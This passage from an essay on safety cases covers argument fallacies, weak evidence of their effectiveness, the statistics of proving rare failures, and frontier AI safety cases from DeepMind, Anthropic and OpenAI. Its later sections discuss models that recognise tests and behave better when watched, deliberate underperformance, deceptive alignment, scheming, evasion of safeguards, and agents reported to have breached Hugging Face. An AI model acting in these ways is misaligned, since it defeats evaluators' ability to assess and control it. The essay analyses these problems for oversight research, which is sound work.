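In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on the same mailing list, Squair (2014) suggested treating "the system is safe" as a scientific hypothesis that people should challenge with independent methods and evidence before they accept it. He said he would have more faith in a safety case if its author rewrote it as an argument that the system is unsafe. This would address Leveson's main complaint, though the author would also need to know that they would not lose their job for making a strong case against the system.

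### Conclusions that do not follow

A safety case can contain accurate evidence and still rely on a fallacy, which is reasoning that may sound convincing but does not support its conclusion. Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease published a taxonomy of fallacies in system safety arguments in 2006. Reviewers can use it to learn what to look for, but having a taxonomy does not show that they catch more mistakes with it.

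The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" was such a mistake. Even if the fleet had a one-in-fifty chance each year of losing an aircraft to this kind of fire, it would have about a 55 per cent chance of going 30 years without such a loss. The aircraft also changed during that time. Its refuelling equipment became permanent in about 1989, so crews could not have learned much about it in the 1970s. The RAF also began to use the fleet more heavily in the late 1990s.

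The wording of a claim can also mislead readers. Tim Kelly, the main developer of GSN, warned in 2008 about diagrams that claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to the hazard log for support. The status of the hazards in the log may be much less clear-cut. The claim also covers only the hazards that someone identified, though a hurried reader may take it to cover every hazard.

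Diagrams can make weak reasoning look stronger. Kelly thought large, colourful diagrams could dazzle the people who draw and review them. Haddon-Cave, who had seen GSN drawings several yards long, warned of "a false comfort in complexity". He also worried that an author who puts "the system is safe" in the top box of a diagram will fill in the rest to match.

### Every case is different

Maibaum and colleagues object that one-off arguments give inspectors little to compare. Two competent inspectors could read the clinic's safety case and disagree about whether 200 hidden messages are enough, and there might be no rule to settle it. Haddon-Cave's proposal to make safety cases shorter and clearer would help both inspectors understand the argument, but they could still disagree about the evidence.

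One reply is to share argument patterns, which are outlines for arguments that engineers often need. A pattern for message-sorting assistants might require four sub-claims, on hazards, error rate, human checks and changes. An inspector could then compare the evidence for each sub-claim across dozens of clinics and would notice at once if a clinic left out human checks.

Kelly also recognised that patterns have a drawback. He warned that when all the safety cases in an industry begin to look alike, their authors may be copying a previously accepted structure without thinking about the system in front of them. The more closely authors have to follow a pattern, the more it resembles a checklist.

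In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very few accounts of anyone reusing a safety case pattern, particularly one from another organisation. They think this is mainly because few people publish their experiences. So it is unclear whether patterns make inspectors' decisions more consistent.

### Do safety cases work?

People who use safety cases tend to think they help. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with nine people, out of 39 practitioners and six academics invited. Seven of the nine said the clear structure of a safety case helped developers and assessors communicate. In a follow-up survey, participants rated the importance of this benefit at 3.86 out of 5, the same score they gave to more rigorous thinking about safety. One analyst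 said that writing down the argument makes people notice assumptions they have no evidence for.

The participants rated the difficulty of navigating large safety cases as the most important problem, followed by the work of updating them when software changes. Some worried that the method was too flexible, because a manufacturer could overlook or omit something dangerous. Nine volunteers can't represent the whole profession, and people who find a method useless may be less willing to spend an hour talking about it. The volunteers also reported how the method affected their work, not how it affected accidents.

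A larger investigation for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, published in 2017, produced seven claims about safety cases and similar arguments, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, make responsibilities clearer and offer an efficient route to certification. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider this a valuable start but point out that the evidence consists entirely of earlier literature, very little of it systematic, and interviews in which people described their own work. They describe published success stories about large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

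The reviewed literature contains no controlled study that compares accidents on similar projects, some using safety cases and others using a different method. Such a study would be very hard to do because serious accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases confidential, and few managers would pay to assure the same system twice. It would also have to compare safety cases with another serious method, since the alternative to a safety case is seldom to do nothing.

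Habli, Alexander and Hawkins sketch a possible study of aircraft software. Researchers would compare a safety case with a detailed log of hazards and with the documents that DO-178C requires. They would first assess how well each method helped engineers understand how software could contribute to an accident, and then count software-related safety events over five years. One plausible hypothesis is that a more rigorous and explicit argument would make very little difference for a familiar braking system but would reduce such events for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft. Nobody has tested this hypothesis, but if it is right, safety cases may be most useful for new technology such as AI.

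The researchers think a safety case always has some effect, because it at least uses money that could have gone into other safety work. If the clinic's doctors pay £20,000 for a document that nobody uses, they give up several hundred hours of a nurse's time.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Independent challenge has the most support from past failures, although that evidence is not experimental. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, so independence alone is not enough. Reviewers also need to read the reports, know enough to question them, talk to the people who use the system and have the power to refuse approval. Kelly wrote that organisations widely recognise the skill of building a safety case but often overlook the skill of criticising one.

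It also seems sensible for authors to search for defeaters and record them, since this gives them a reason to look for bad news. But BAE Systems also recorded doubts when it marked 40 per cent of the hazards "open", and three organisations still approved the work. A list of doubts would have been more useful if the ministry had had a firm rule against signing off the safety case while a hazard that could destroy the aircraft remained open.

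Another remedy is to keep checking the claims once the system is in use. Safe Autonomy, a blog about the safety of automated vehicles, describes indicators that are each tied to one claim in the safety case. If an indicator goes outside its limit, the claim is false and somebody has to respond. The clinic, which receives about 60 emergencies a month, could count the misplaced ones that the nurse finds. Finding five every month would disprove the claim that the assistant puts fewer than one in fifty emergencies in a lower queue.

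Seven of the nine participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues recommended starting a safety case early and updating it often. As with the other remedies, nobody has measured how much this reduces accidents, but frequent updates do test the authors' claims against facts they did not select. Comparing the Nimrod safety case's figure of one leak in a million flying hours with the fleet's maintenance records would have exposed the error. The records existed, but nobody had the job of making that comparison.

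## How rare a failure can either approach demonstrate?

When the clinic tested its assistant on 1,000 old emergency messages, the assistant put 11 in a lower queue. This is good evidence for a target of one in fifty, because an assistant that misplaced one in fifty would have only about a 2 per cent chance of misplacing so few. Many safety targets are much stricter. In civil aviation, the usual limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. The amount of testing needed to demonstrate a target grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure.

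### What a clean test supports

Suppose the assistant sorts *n* emergency messages without an error. If its true probability of misplacing an emergency is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n*

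To support a claim of fewer than one error in a thousand, the developer needs about 3,000 trials without an error. An assistant with a higher error rate would pass that test less than one time in twenty. For a claim of fewer than one error in ten thousand, the developer needs about 30,000 such trials. The clinic receives two emergencies a day, so it would need four years to collect 3,000 from its own patients and 41 years to collect 30,000.

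The calculation also assumes that the trials represent real use and are independent. Suppose the developer has 100 old messages and uses a language model to reword each one thirty times. If all the versions of a message succeed or fail together, the 3,000 trials count as only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

For a system that runs continuously, testing is counted in hours instead of trials. Supporting a claimed rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or 342,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running in parallel, it would take 342 years.

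Each failure during the test raises the bound:

| Failures in the test | Upper bound after 3,000 trials | Trials for a bound of one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in a thousand | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 in a thousand | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 2.1 in a thousand | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 2.6 in a thousand | about 7,750 |

Raising confidence in the same claim to 99 per cent requires more trials. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives a figure of 4,603 trials without failure, or 6,635 successful trials if there is also one failure. Some regulators, such as those in the British nuclear industry, would not accept any failure during the test, even though the statistics allow for one, according to *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007).

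### The results of 1993

Two papers published in 1993 applied this kind of reasoning to software that people's lives depend on. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With ten copies on test, engineers would wait 114,155 years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. (Habli and colleagues attach the first figure to a rate of one in a billion per hour, but that target is ten times less strict.)

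Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two possible shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from debugging. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

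The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that gives a failure probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, that probability could be as high as one in a hundred. Knight and Leveson had tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more simultaneous failures than it would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who work separately can still make errors on the same inputs.

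Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found a similar limit using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. Someone with no prior opinion who watches a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. They can be 95 per cent confident only that it will run for the next 53 hours. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, they would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours. A strong prior belief shortens the test, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief, which needs evidence of its own.

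They also found diminishing returns in the test records of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. Debugging removes the faults that show up often, and the remaining ones take longer to find and matter less individually. Engineers also can't assume that a repair worked, since it may introduce a new fault.

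Neither paper shows that extremely reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini thought engineers might build it but would not know they had succeeded until after a great deal of use. Butler and Finelli saw only two options, to relax the requirements or to give up on demonstrating them by experiment, and liked neither. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the system around the software so that the software does not need to be so reliable. They cited British nuclear guidance under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands.

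The clinic already follows this advice. If the assistant misplaces one in fifty emergencies and a nurse catches nine in ten of those, the overall rate is one in 500. This holds only if she does that well on the assistant's own mistakes, which are harder to spot than most emergencies.

Testing for very rare failures can be practical when a system receives inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, engineers could check their one-in-a-billion target in about 16 days. The clinic's assistant is somewhat similar. At one message a second, it could sort 30,000 test messages in under nine hours. It would be harder to find 30,000 genuine emergencies and establish which queue each belongs in.

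Looking back, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then shifted to whether the test equipment worked and whether the method for judging the answers was right. They also denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In their view, the limit depends on the system, the evidence about it and what is known about similar systems.

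### What an integrity level promises

The electronic-safety standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, each corresponding to a range of failure rates. Engineers choose a level according to how much a safety function has to reduce risk. The last column applies the 3/*n* rule to the less strict end of each range.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for continuous functions | Failures per demand, for functions that seldom operate | Clean evidence for 95 per cent confidence |
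|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 years or 30,000 demands |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,400 years or 3,000 demands |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 340 years or 300 demands |
| 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 34 years or 30 demands |

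Testing can support the per-demand figures for a simple shutdown system, but not the hourly figures at the higher levels. Habli and colleagues cite an estimate that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate software failure rates of between one per 1,000 hours and one per 10,000 hours, which falls short of even level 1. The standard therefore prescribes techniques for developing and checking software, with more rigour at higher levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at level 4, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

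The link between the techniques and the failure rates rests mainly on expert judgement. Felix Redmill, quoted by Habli and colleagues, wrote in 2000 that the choice of techniques for each level came from "value judgements" about what would support a reasonable claim. Guerra and Sheridan, who assess nuclear software, say in *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification* (2014) that it is often infeasible to justify this link. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what reliability they could claim after following the practices for a given level.

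A method's past successes are only limited evidence that its next product will be reliable enough. Suppose all ten products of a method reached the required reliability. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer with no prior opinion should give the next product a probability of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92 per cent, of doing the same. For 99 per cent, the method would need 98 successes and no failures. Both figures assume that the new product resembles the earlier ones and that someone has established that each of those succeeded.

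DO-178B, the older guidelines for aircraft software, avoided part of the problem by stating that reaching a given software level does not imply any particular failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators still needed extreme reliability and had settled for a method that could not show it. The best reply is the safety record that Rushby describes. For example, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 300 million hours in 20 years, which would support a rate of one failure per 100 million hours if none occurred. But people were on board while this evidence accumulated, and Rushby notes that it is unclear how far the record applies to new kinds of system.

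Another defence of the prescribed techniques comes from Littlewood and Strigini, who argued in 2011 that good practice is evidence that software may contain no faults, rather than evidence that it fails at some small rate. If engineers are 95 per cent sure that a short shutdown program is perfect, they have a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on thousands of years of testing. This defence doesn't help the clinic, whose assistant is known to make mistakes. A claim of perfection would be very hard to believe for any model that learned its task from examples.

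### Adding a second line of argument

A safety case can support the same claim with several lines of argument, so a mistake in one does not necessarily invalidate the case. British nuclear regulators expect two lines of argument for software that matters to safety. Guerra and Sheridan describe the first as "production excellence", which covers good development practice and testing, and the second as independent checks that build confidence in the finished system. The argument for the computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B power station had two parts. The aim was to show no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but the regulators were not confident enough in that figure and accepted one in 1,000 instead.

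Suppose the clinic has two lines of argument for the claim that its assistant misplaces fewer than one emergency in fifty. One is the test on old messages, and the doctors think there is a 5 per cent chance that it misleads them. The other is a review of recent live messages, with a 10 per cent chance. The doctors still have good grounds for the claim if either line is sound, so the remaining doubt is the chance that both are unsound:

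> joint doubt = 5% × the chance that the second line is unsound if the first is

| Chance that the second line is unsound if the first is | Joint doubt |
|---|---|
| 10%, because the lines fail independently | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 100% | 5% |

In the last row, the second line adds nothing. This could happen if the same two nurses decided which messages were emergencies in both the test and the review. If neither recognises an unusual sign of a stroke, they will count the same misplaced message as correctly sorted both times. Comparing the assistant's choices with later hospital admissions would give a more independent check.

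People are poor at judging how independent their evidence is. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a study of physicists who measured constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, the physicists overestimated the accuracy of their results, even though many separate groups checked one another's work.

Littlewood and Wright modelled a claim supported both by testing and by a mathematical check that a program meets its specification. In one plausible example, adding the check cut the doubt to a third of its previous level. In others, a successful check lowered confidence in the claim. This can happen partly because, in their model, a program always passes the check if the specification is wrong but might fail if the specification is right. A pass is therefore some evidence that the specification is wrong. If the people who judge the test results rely on the same specification,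 the pass also casts doubt on the tests. Littlewood and Wright do not claim that real experts' judgements will behave this way. But their result means that the 5 per cent ceiling in the table holds only if learning about the second line leaves the doubts about the first unchanged.

A second line of argument is most useful against doubts that more testing can't remove. In an example from Bloomfield and Littlewood, a test would leave 1 per cent doubt if all its assumptions held, but there is a 1 per cent chance that they don't. The total doubt is then about 2 per cent. No number of extra trials can guarantee that it will fall below 1 per cent, because they rely on the same assumptions.

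Extra arguments for a claim increase confidence in it but do not make it stricter. Two sound arguments that the failure rate is below one in fifty do not show that it is below one in 2,500. To reach a lower failure rate, the clinic needs a better assistant or another safeguard, along with evidence of how well the assistant and safeguards work together.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that diverse lines of argument might also help with frontier models. Its authors expect high confidence to be very hard to reach even in the lowest-level claims, especially those about future events, and harder still in a whole safety case.

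### What breaks the assumptions for AI

The 3/*n* rule requires a fixed system and independent trials drawn from the conditions of real use. AI systems can violate these requirements in several ways.

**Users who search for failures.** Suppose one message in a million makes a model give dangerous instructions. A random test of 3,000 messages will almost certainly find no failures. But someone who wants the instructions will try variations until one works. If they publish it, the model could fail nearly every time a reader copies it. Even at the clinic, patients may learn that "chest pain" gets a quick answer and start to include it in requests for repeat prescriptions, which would make real emergencies harder to spot. Developers can hire people to attack a model, but a failed attack mainly shows how hard the model was for those people to break in the time they had.

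**Updated models.** Trials without a failure are evidence about the version the developer tested. If the developer changes the clinic's language model every month, each version will handle only about 60 of the clinic's real emergencies. Even if a version sorts all 60 correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate is almost one in twenty. Rerunning the old test messages on every version helps only as long as they stay out of the training data.

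**Shifting inputs.** Suppose the assistant has completed 3,000 trials without an error. The next winter, 2 per cent of emergencies involve a new illness, and the assistant misplaces half of them. Its error rate is now at least 1 per cent, ten times the bound from the test, although the assistant hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. A developer can watch for signs that messages are changing, but the staff may learn of the new illness only after the first patients have written in.

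In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators reported that some frontier models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and sometimes mentioned this in their written reasoning. In some experiments, models misbehaved less when they appeared to recognise a test. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use. Much of this evidence comes from artificial scenarios, so it does not establish how often such misbehaviour occurs in ordinary use.

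If a model recognises every test and behaves well whenever it does, a million clean trials provide no more evidence about its behaviour in use than ten. If it recognises 90 per cent of the tests, only 300 of 3,000 trials are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Evaluators don't know which 300 those are, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The unrecognised tests may also differ from real use in other ways.

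Evaluators can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real requests, and can monitor the model after release. But monitoring may reveal a serious failure only after it has harmed someone. A model's ability to recognise tests also weakens arguments that look independent. Two laboratories might test the same model with different questions and staff, but if the model recognises both sets of tests, both could reach the same wrong conclusion.

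## How far do today's safety cases for frontier AI get?

By the end of 2026, Google DeepMind had published a safety case for one model, Anthropic had published reports arguing that the risk from its models was low, and OpenAI said it was using safety cases internally. Outsiders can look for faults in the published arguments. A team that spent three months on Google DeepMind's safety case found that it sets no measurable limit on harm, and that its test results only weakly support its conclusion about the model in use.

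### The proposals of 2024

In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Joshua Clymer and three co-authors asked how a developer could justify releasing a model that might cause a catastrophe, meaning billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. They sorted the possible arguments into four families. This table lists the families, and its last column adds an example of a fact that would defeat each one.

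| Family | What the developer argues | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. | A user gets it to do something it failed to do in tests. |
| Control | The model might try, but the safeguards around it would stop it. | The model or a user finds a way round the safeguards. |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but will not try. | It behaves well only when it recognises a test. |
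| Deference | AI advisers that have earned people's trust judge the model safe. | The advisers have the same faults as the model. |

Inability is the simplest of these arguments to make, but it stops holding as a developer's models improve. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. After that, OpenAI could hardly argue that its best models could not carry out a cyber attack. It would have to show that its safeguards work or that the models will not attack anyone.

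Buhl and colleagues, writing later in 2024, focused more on how companies and regulators would use safety cases. They wanted system-level safety cases to complement company-wide safety frameworks. The developer would write the safety case before a major decision, somebody else would review it, and the board or a regulator would then decide. They expected an explicit argument to make gaps in a risk assessment easier to spot. They also thought safety cases would let a company commit to an outcome, such as "the safeguards are sufficient", before anyone knows which safeguards a future model will need.

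They acknowledged that the method was at an early stage. Researchers did not know how to show reliably that much more dangerous systems were safe, and developers and regulators still had to find enough people who could review a safety case.

### A template for cyber attacks

Arthur Goemans and six co-authors turned the inability argument into a template, *Safety case template for frontier AI: A cyber inability argument* (2024), written in the CAE notation. It works down from the top claim to the test results:

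1. The top claim is that the model lacks capabilities that would pose an unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developer lists risk models, which are accounts of how the model could lead to harm. It might help a novice carry out a familiar kind of attack, for example, or help an expert invent a new one.
3. For each risk model, the developer chooses proxy tasks. These stand in for the real attack, since nobody can test a model by letting it attack a hospital.
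4. The developer fixes the conditions of the test, such as which tools the model has and how many attempts it gets.
5. The evidence is that the model fails the tasks under those conditions.

Most developers already ran tests like these. The template adds the reasons for treating a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety, and a reviewer can question each reason. The list of risk models may be incomplete. A proxy task may be harder than the real attack, in which case the model's failure proves little. The evaluators may have been worse than a determined criminal at getting the model to perform well.

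The hardest step is getting from "it did not succeed in our tests" to "it cannot succeed in use". Suppose evaluators let a model try 100 times to break into a test network, and it fails every time. If its true chance of success is one in 200 per attempt and the attempts are independent, it had about a 61 per cent chance of failing all 100. A criminal who pays for 1,000 attempts at the same odds would have a better than 99 per cent chance of getting in at least once, so the claim that the model cannot succeed would be false even though the test result was accurate.

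Models also improve after release, even without retraining, because users write better prompts and scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps. Buhl and colleagues' own sketch handles this with a safety margin. The developer estimates how much a year of better prompts and scaffolding would add to the model's abilities, allows for some further training, and claims only that the model would still be below the danger line. Once improvements use up the margin, the safety case expires and the developer has to write a new one.

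Adding a safety margin to test results is better than ignoring the gap between tests and real use, but choosing its size requires a forecast. Buhl and colleagues would justify the size by extrapolating past trends, which works badly if someone discovers a much better way to use the model. No margin helps if the model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms on it.

### Starting from the whole system

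The cyber template is about a model, whereas safety engineers usually start from the system in which people use it. Ibrahim Habli and six colleagues take that approach in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated one connects the technical evidence to the social setting, and a grounded one follows established safety practice, including the rule that effort should be proportionate to risk. They intend the argument for both narrow systems and general-purpose models.

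A BIG argument for the clinic would cover the assistant, the nurse, the web page and the patients who have trouble writing in English. The language model underlying the assistant would be one branch of the argument. This structure makes it easier to see how a model's faults reach people, but the company that trained the model cannot write such an argument for every clinic, law firm and school that uses it.

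Lee and colleagues take a more modular approach in their January 2026 paper, which offers reusable templates that developers can adapt to different systems. Each template has a set structure of claims, arguments and evidence. Such templates have the same advantages as the argument patterns of older industries, and the same risk that developers will copy them without thinking.

### The York critique

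Feakins and colleagues at the University of York support the idea of safety cases for frontier AI, but they mainly criticize the narrow focus on the moment of release. The typical argument is that a finished model is safe because tests did not reveal a problem. They say that in aerospace, the argument that an engine is safe rests on the engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests in which nothing fails are only one part of it.

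Before release, AI developers make decisions that affect safety, such as whether to filter material about biological weapons out of the training data and whether to use a design that performs better but hides more of the model's reasoning. A safety case written at release can report the results of those decisions, but it comes too late to influence them.

They also found a missing step in the cyber template. One of its claims, that the system poses no risk of a novel cyber attack, rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. Safety cases are supposed to prevent this gap, which leaves readers to work out for themselves why the evidence justifies such a sweeping claim.

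Another objection is that developers who consider only catastrophes have no clear way to handle a fault that is harmless in one setting and disastrous in another. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a model whose goal differs from the one its developers intended. It is unclear whether this becomes a hazard only once the expected damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides. An engineer would normally record the fault first and then assess how likely and how serious its effects are.

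They think this matters greatly for the whole effort, because the 2024 proposals recommend safety cases partly on the grounds that other dangerous industries use them. If developers use the name without the techniques, they cannot rely on the reputation safety cases have in those industries. This is right, although that reputation rests on little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

Some of the criticism is about emphasis. Clymer and his co-authors deliberately limited their paper to release decisions, and noted that developers could adapt the framework to training decisions. Buhl and colleagues mention safety cases that begin before a system exists. But neither paper works out what such a safety case would contain.

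### An argument that begins before training

Feakins and colleagues therefore drew one in GSN. The top goal is that the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events: the model helping somebody with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

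Their discussion of weapons shows how the reasoning would go:

1. The model can help with weapons because its training data included relevant information. The developers cannot remove all of it, because there is too much data.
2. They train the model on human feedback so that it refuses dangerous requests. This works imperfectly.
3. They add deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
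4. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. The owner also has to consider side effects, such as a model that flatters its users more because of the training on human feedback.

Many AI documents omit the last step, in which somebody accepts responsibility for the remaining risk and explains why it is tolerable. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, used deliberative alignment to reduce scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A system card could present that reduction as a success and stop there, but a safety case would also have to justify accepting the scheming that remains.

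British regulators usually ask whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this principle can help with existential risks, where multiplying the probability by a seemingly infinite harm gives no useful answer. It is hard to see how, because if the harm is infinite, no precaution costs too much, and the principle would forbid every release that carries any such risk. Developers would still need to agree on a limit on acceptable risk.

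The worked example is an outline, and its evidence comes from published research rather than tests of a particular model. Its lowest goals rest directly on that evidence. GSN allows this, but a paper on how to filter training data does not show that a given developer filtered its own data well enough. Anyone using the outline would have to add an argument linking the evidence to the goals, as would a user of the cyber template.

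### Will anyone have time to write one?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) that AI companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. He thinks developers are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify high confidence if AI advances quickly, because nobody knows how to write one for a very capable model and a company in a race will not wait years to find out. A risk report gives the developer's view of how large the risk is, with the evidence for and against, and can conclude that the risk is high.

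He also thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people think less clearly. This resembles Leveson's worry about confirmation bias. That bias should be weaker in an employee whose job is to estimate the risk.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has in effect described paper safety, whereas a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. This is a fair answer to the point about clear thinking, at least for authors who follow the advice, but it does not answer the point about speed. A safety case that begins before training and continues until the model is retired takes more work than one written at release, so a hurried developer is even less likely to produce it.

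The disagreement also matters less if risk reports contain arguments that outsiders can check, as Anthropic's do.

### Anthropic's risk reports

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Anthropic, 2024) outlines three safety cases for models more capable than those Anthropic had at the time. The company warned that nothing in the document was "a commitment or a plan". Since then, it has mostly written risk reports.

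The first covered sabotage by the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning actions the models might take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was "very low but not negligible" and that this conclusion would also hold for future models within a stated scope. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw both the full and redacted versions and agreed with Anthropic's assessment, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR said it had judged Anthropic's argument without building an independent case, which would have been a much larger job.

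In early 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It examined a version dated 11 February and a revised one received on 3 March, and it expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision (METR, 2026). In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but wanted more analysis in places. A reader can compare the two versions and the two reviews, which is far more than anyone outside BAE Systems could do with the Nimrod safety case.

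METR was less satisfied with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". This objection is an undercutting defeater, so the risk may still have been very low.

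These reports have a top claim, an argument and evidence, so they are closer to safety cases than their name suggests. But they lack a precise acceptance criterion. "Very low" could mean one in a thousand to one reader and one in a million to another, so two people could agree with the claim but disagree about whether to release the model.

Outside review is not guaranteed either. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, could have asked for an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so. The risk report covered events up to 15 July, and thezvi remarked that a gap of about a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long.

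### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI took up safety cases after the Hugging Face breach, publishing *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. The guidelines call for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for how well it did. Ideally, the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called these "an aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

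The guidelines cover technical safeguards and the investigation of incidents, but the rules about people are the most interesting ones for a reader who remembers how three organisations approved the Nimrod. The journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes them in detail:

- Somebody other than the author writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond to it.
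- Senior leaders then review the safety case. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
- Internal oversight bodies can read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is valid.
- If somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

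IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the leaders responsible for a training run are also accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to care about the safety case, but perhaps also to prefer one that looks good.

The written dissent is close to the countercase that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. It makes one person responsible for finding bad news and records what the company knew. The vetoes are stronger than advice, but all the listed holders are senior employees. Thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff. He called the guidelines "a good aspirational list" but did not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was also uneasy about the habit of listing risks, with reason, since a list cannot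 include risks nobody thought of.

The guidelines partly answer the York critique because they apply during training, when the company can still change what the model learns. Earlier proposals focused on release and barely covered training. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover deployment, inside or outside the company.

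By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move. During research, the company relies mainly on containing and monitoring the model because it cannot yet trust the model's aims. As the model gains wider access, its alignment (how well its aims match what people intend) matters more. In Clymer's terms, OpenAI begins with a control argument and later adds a trustworthiness argument.

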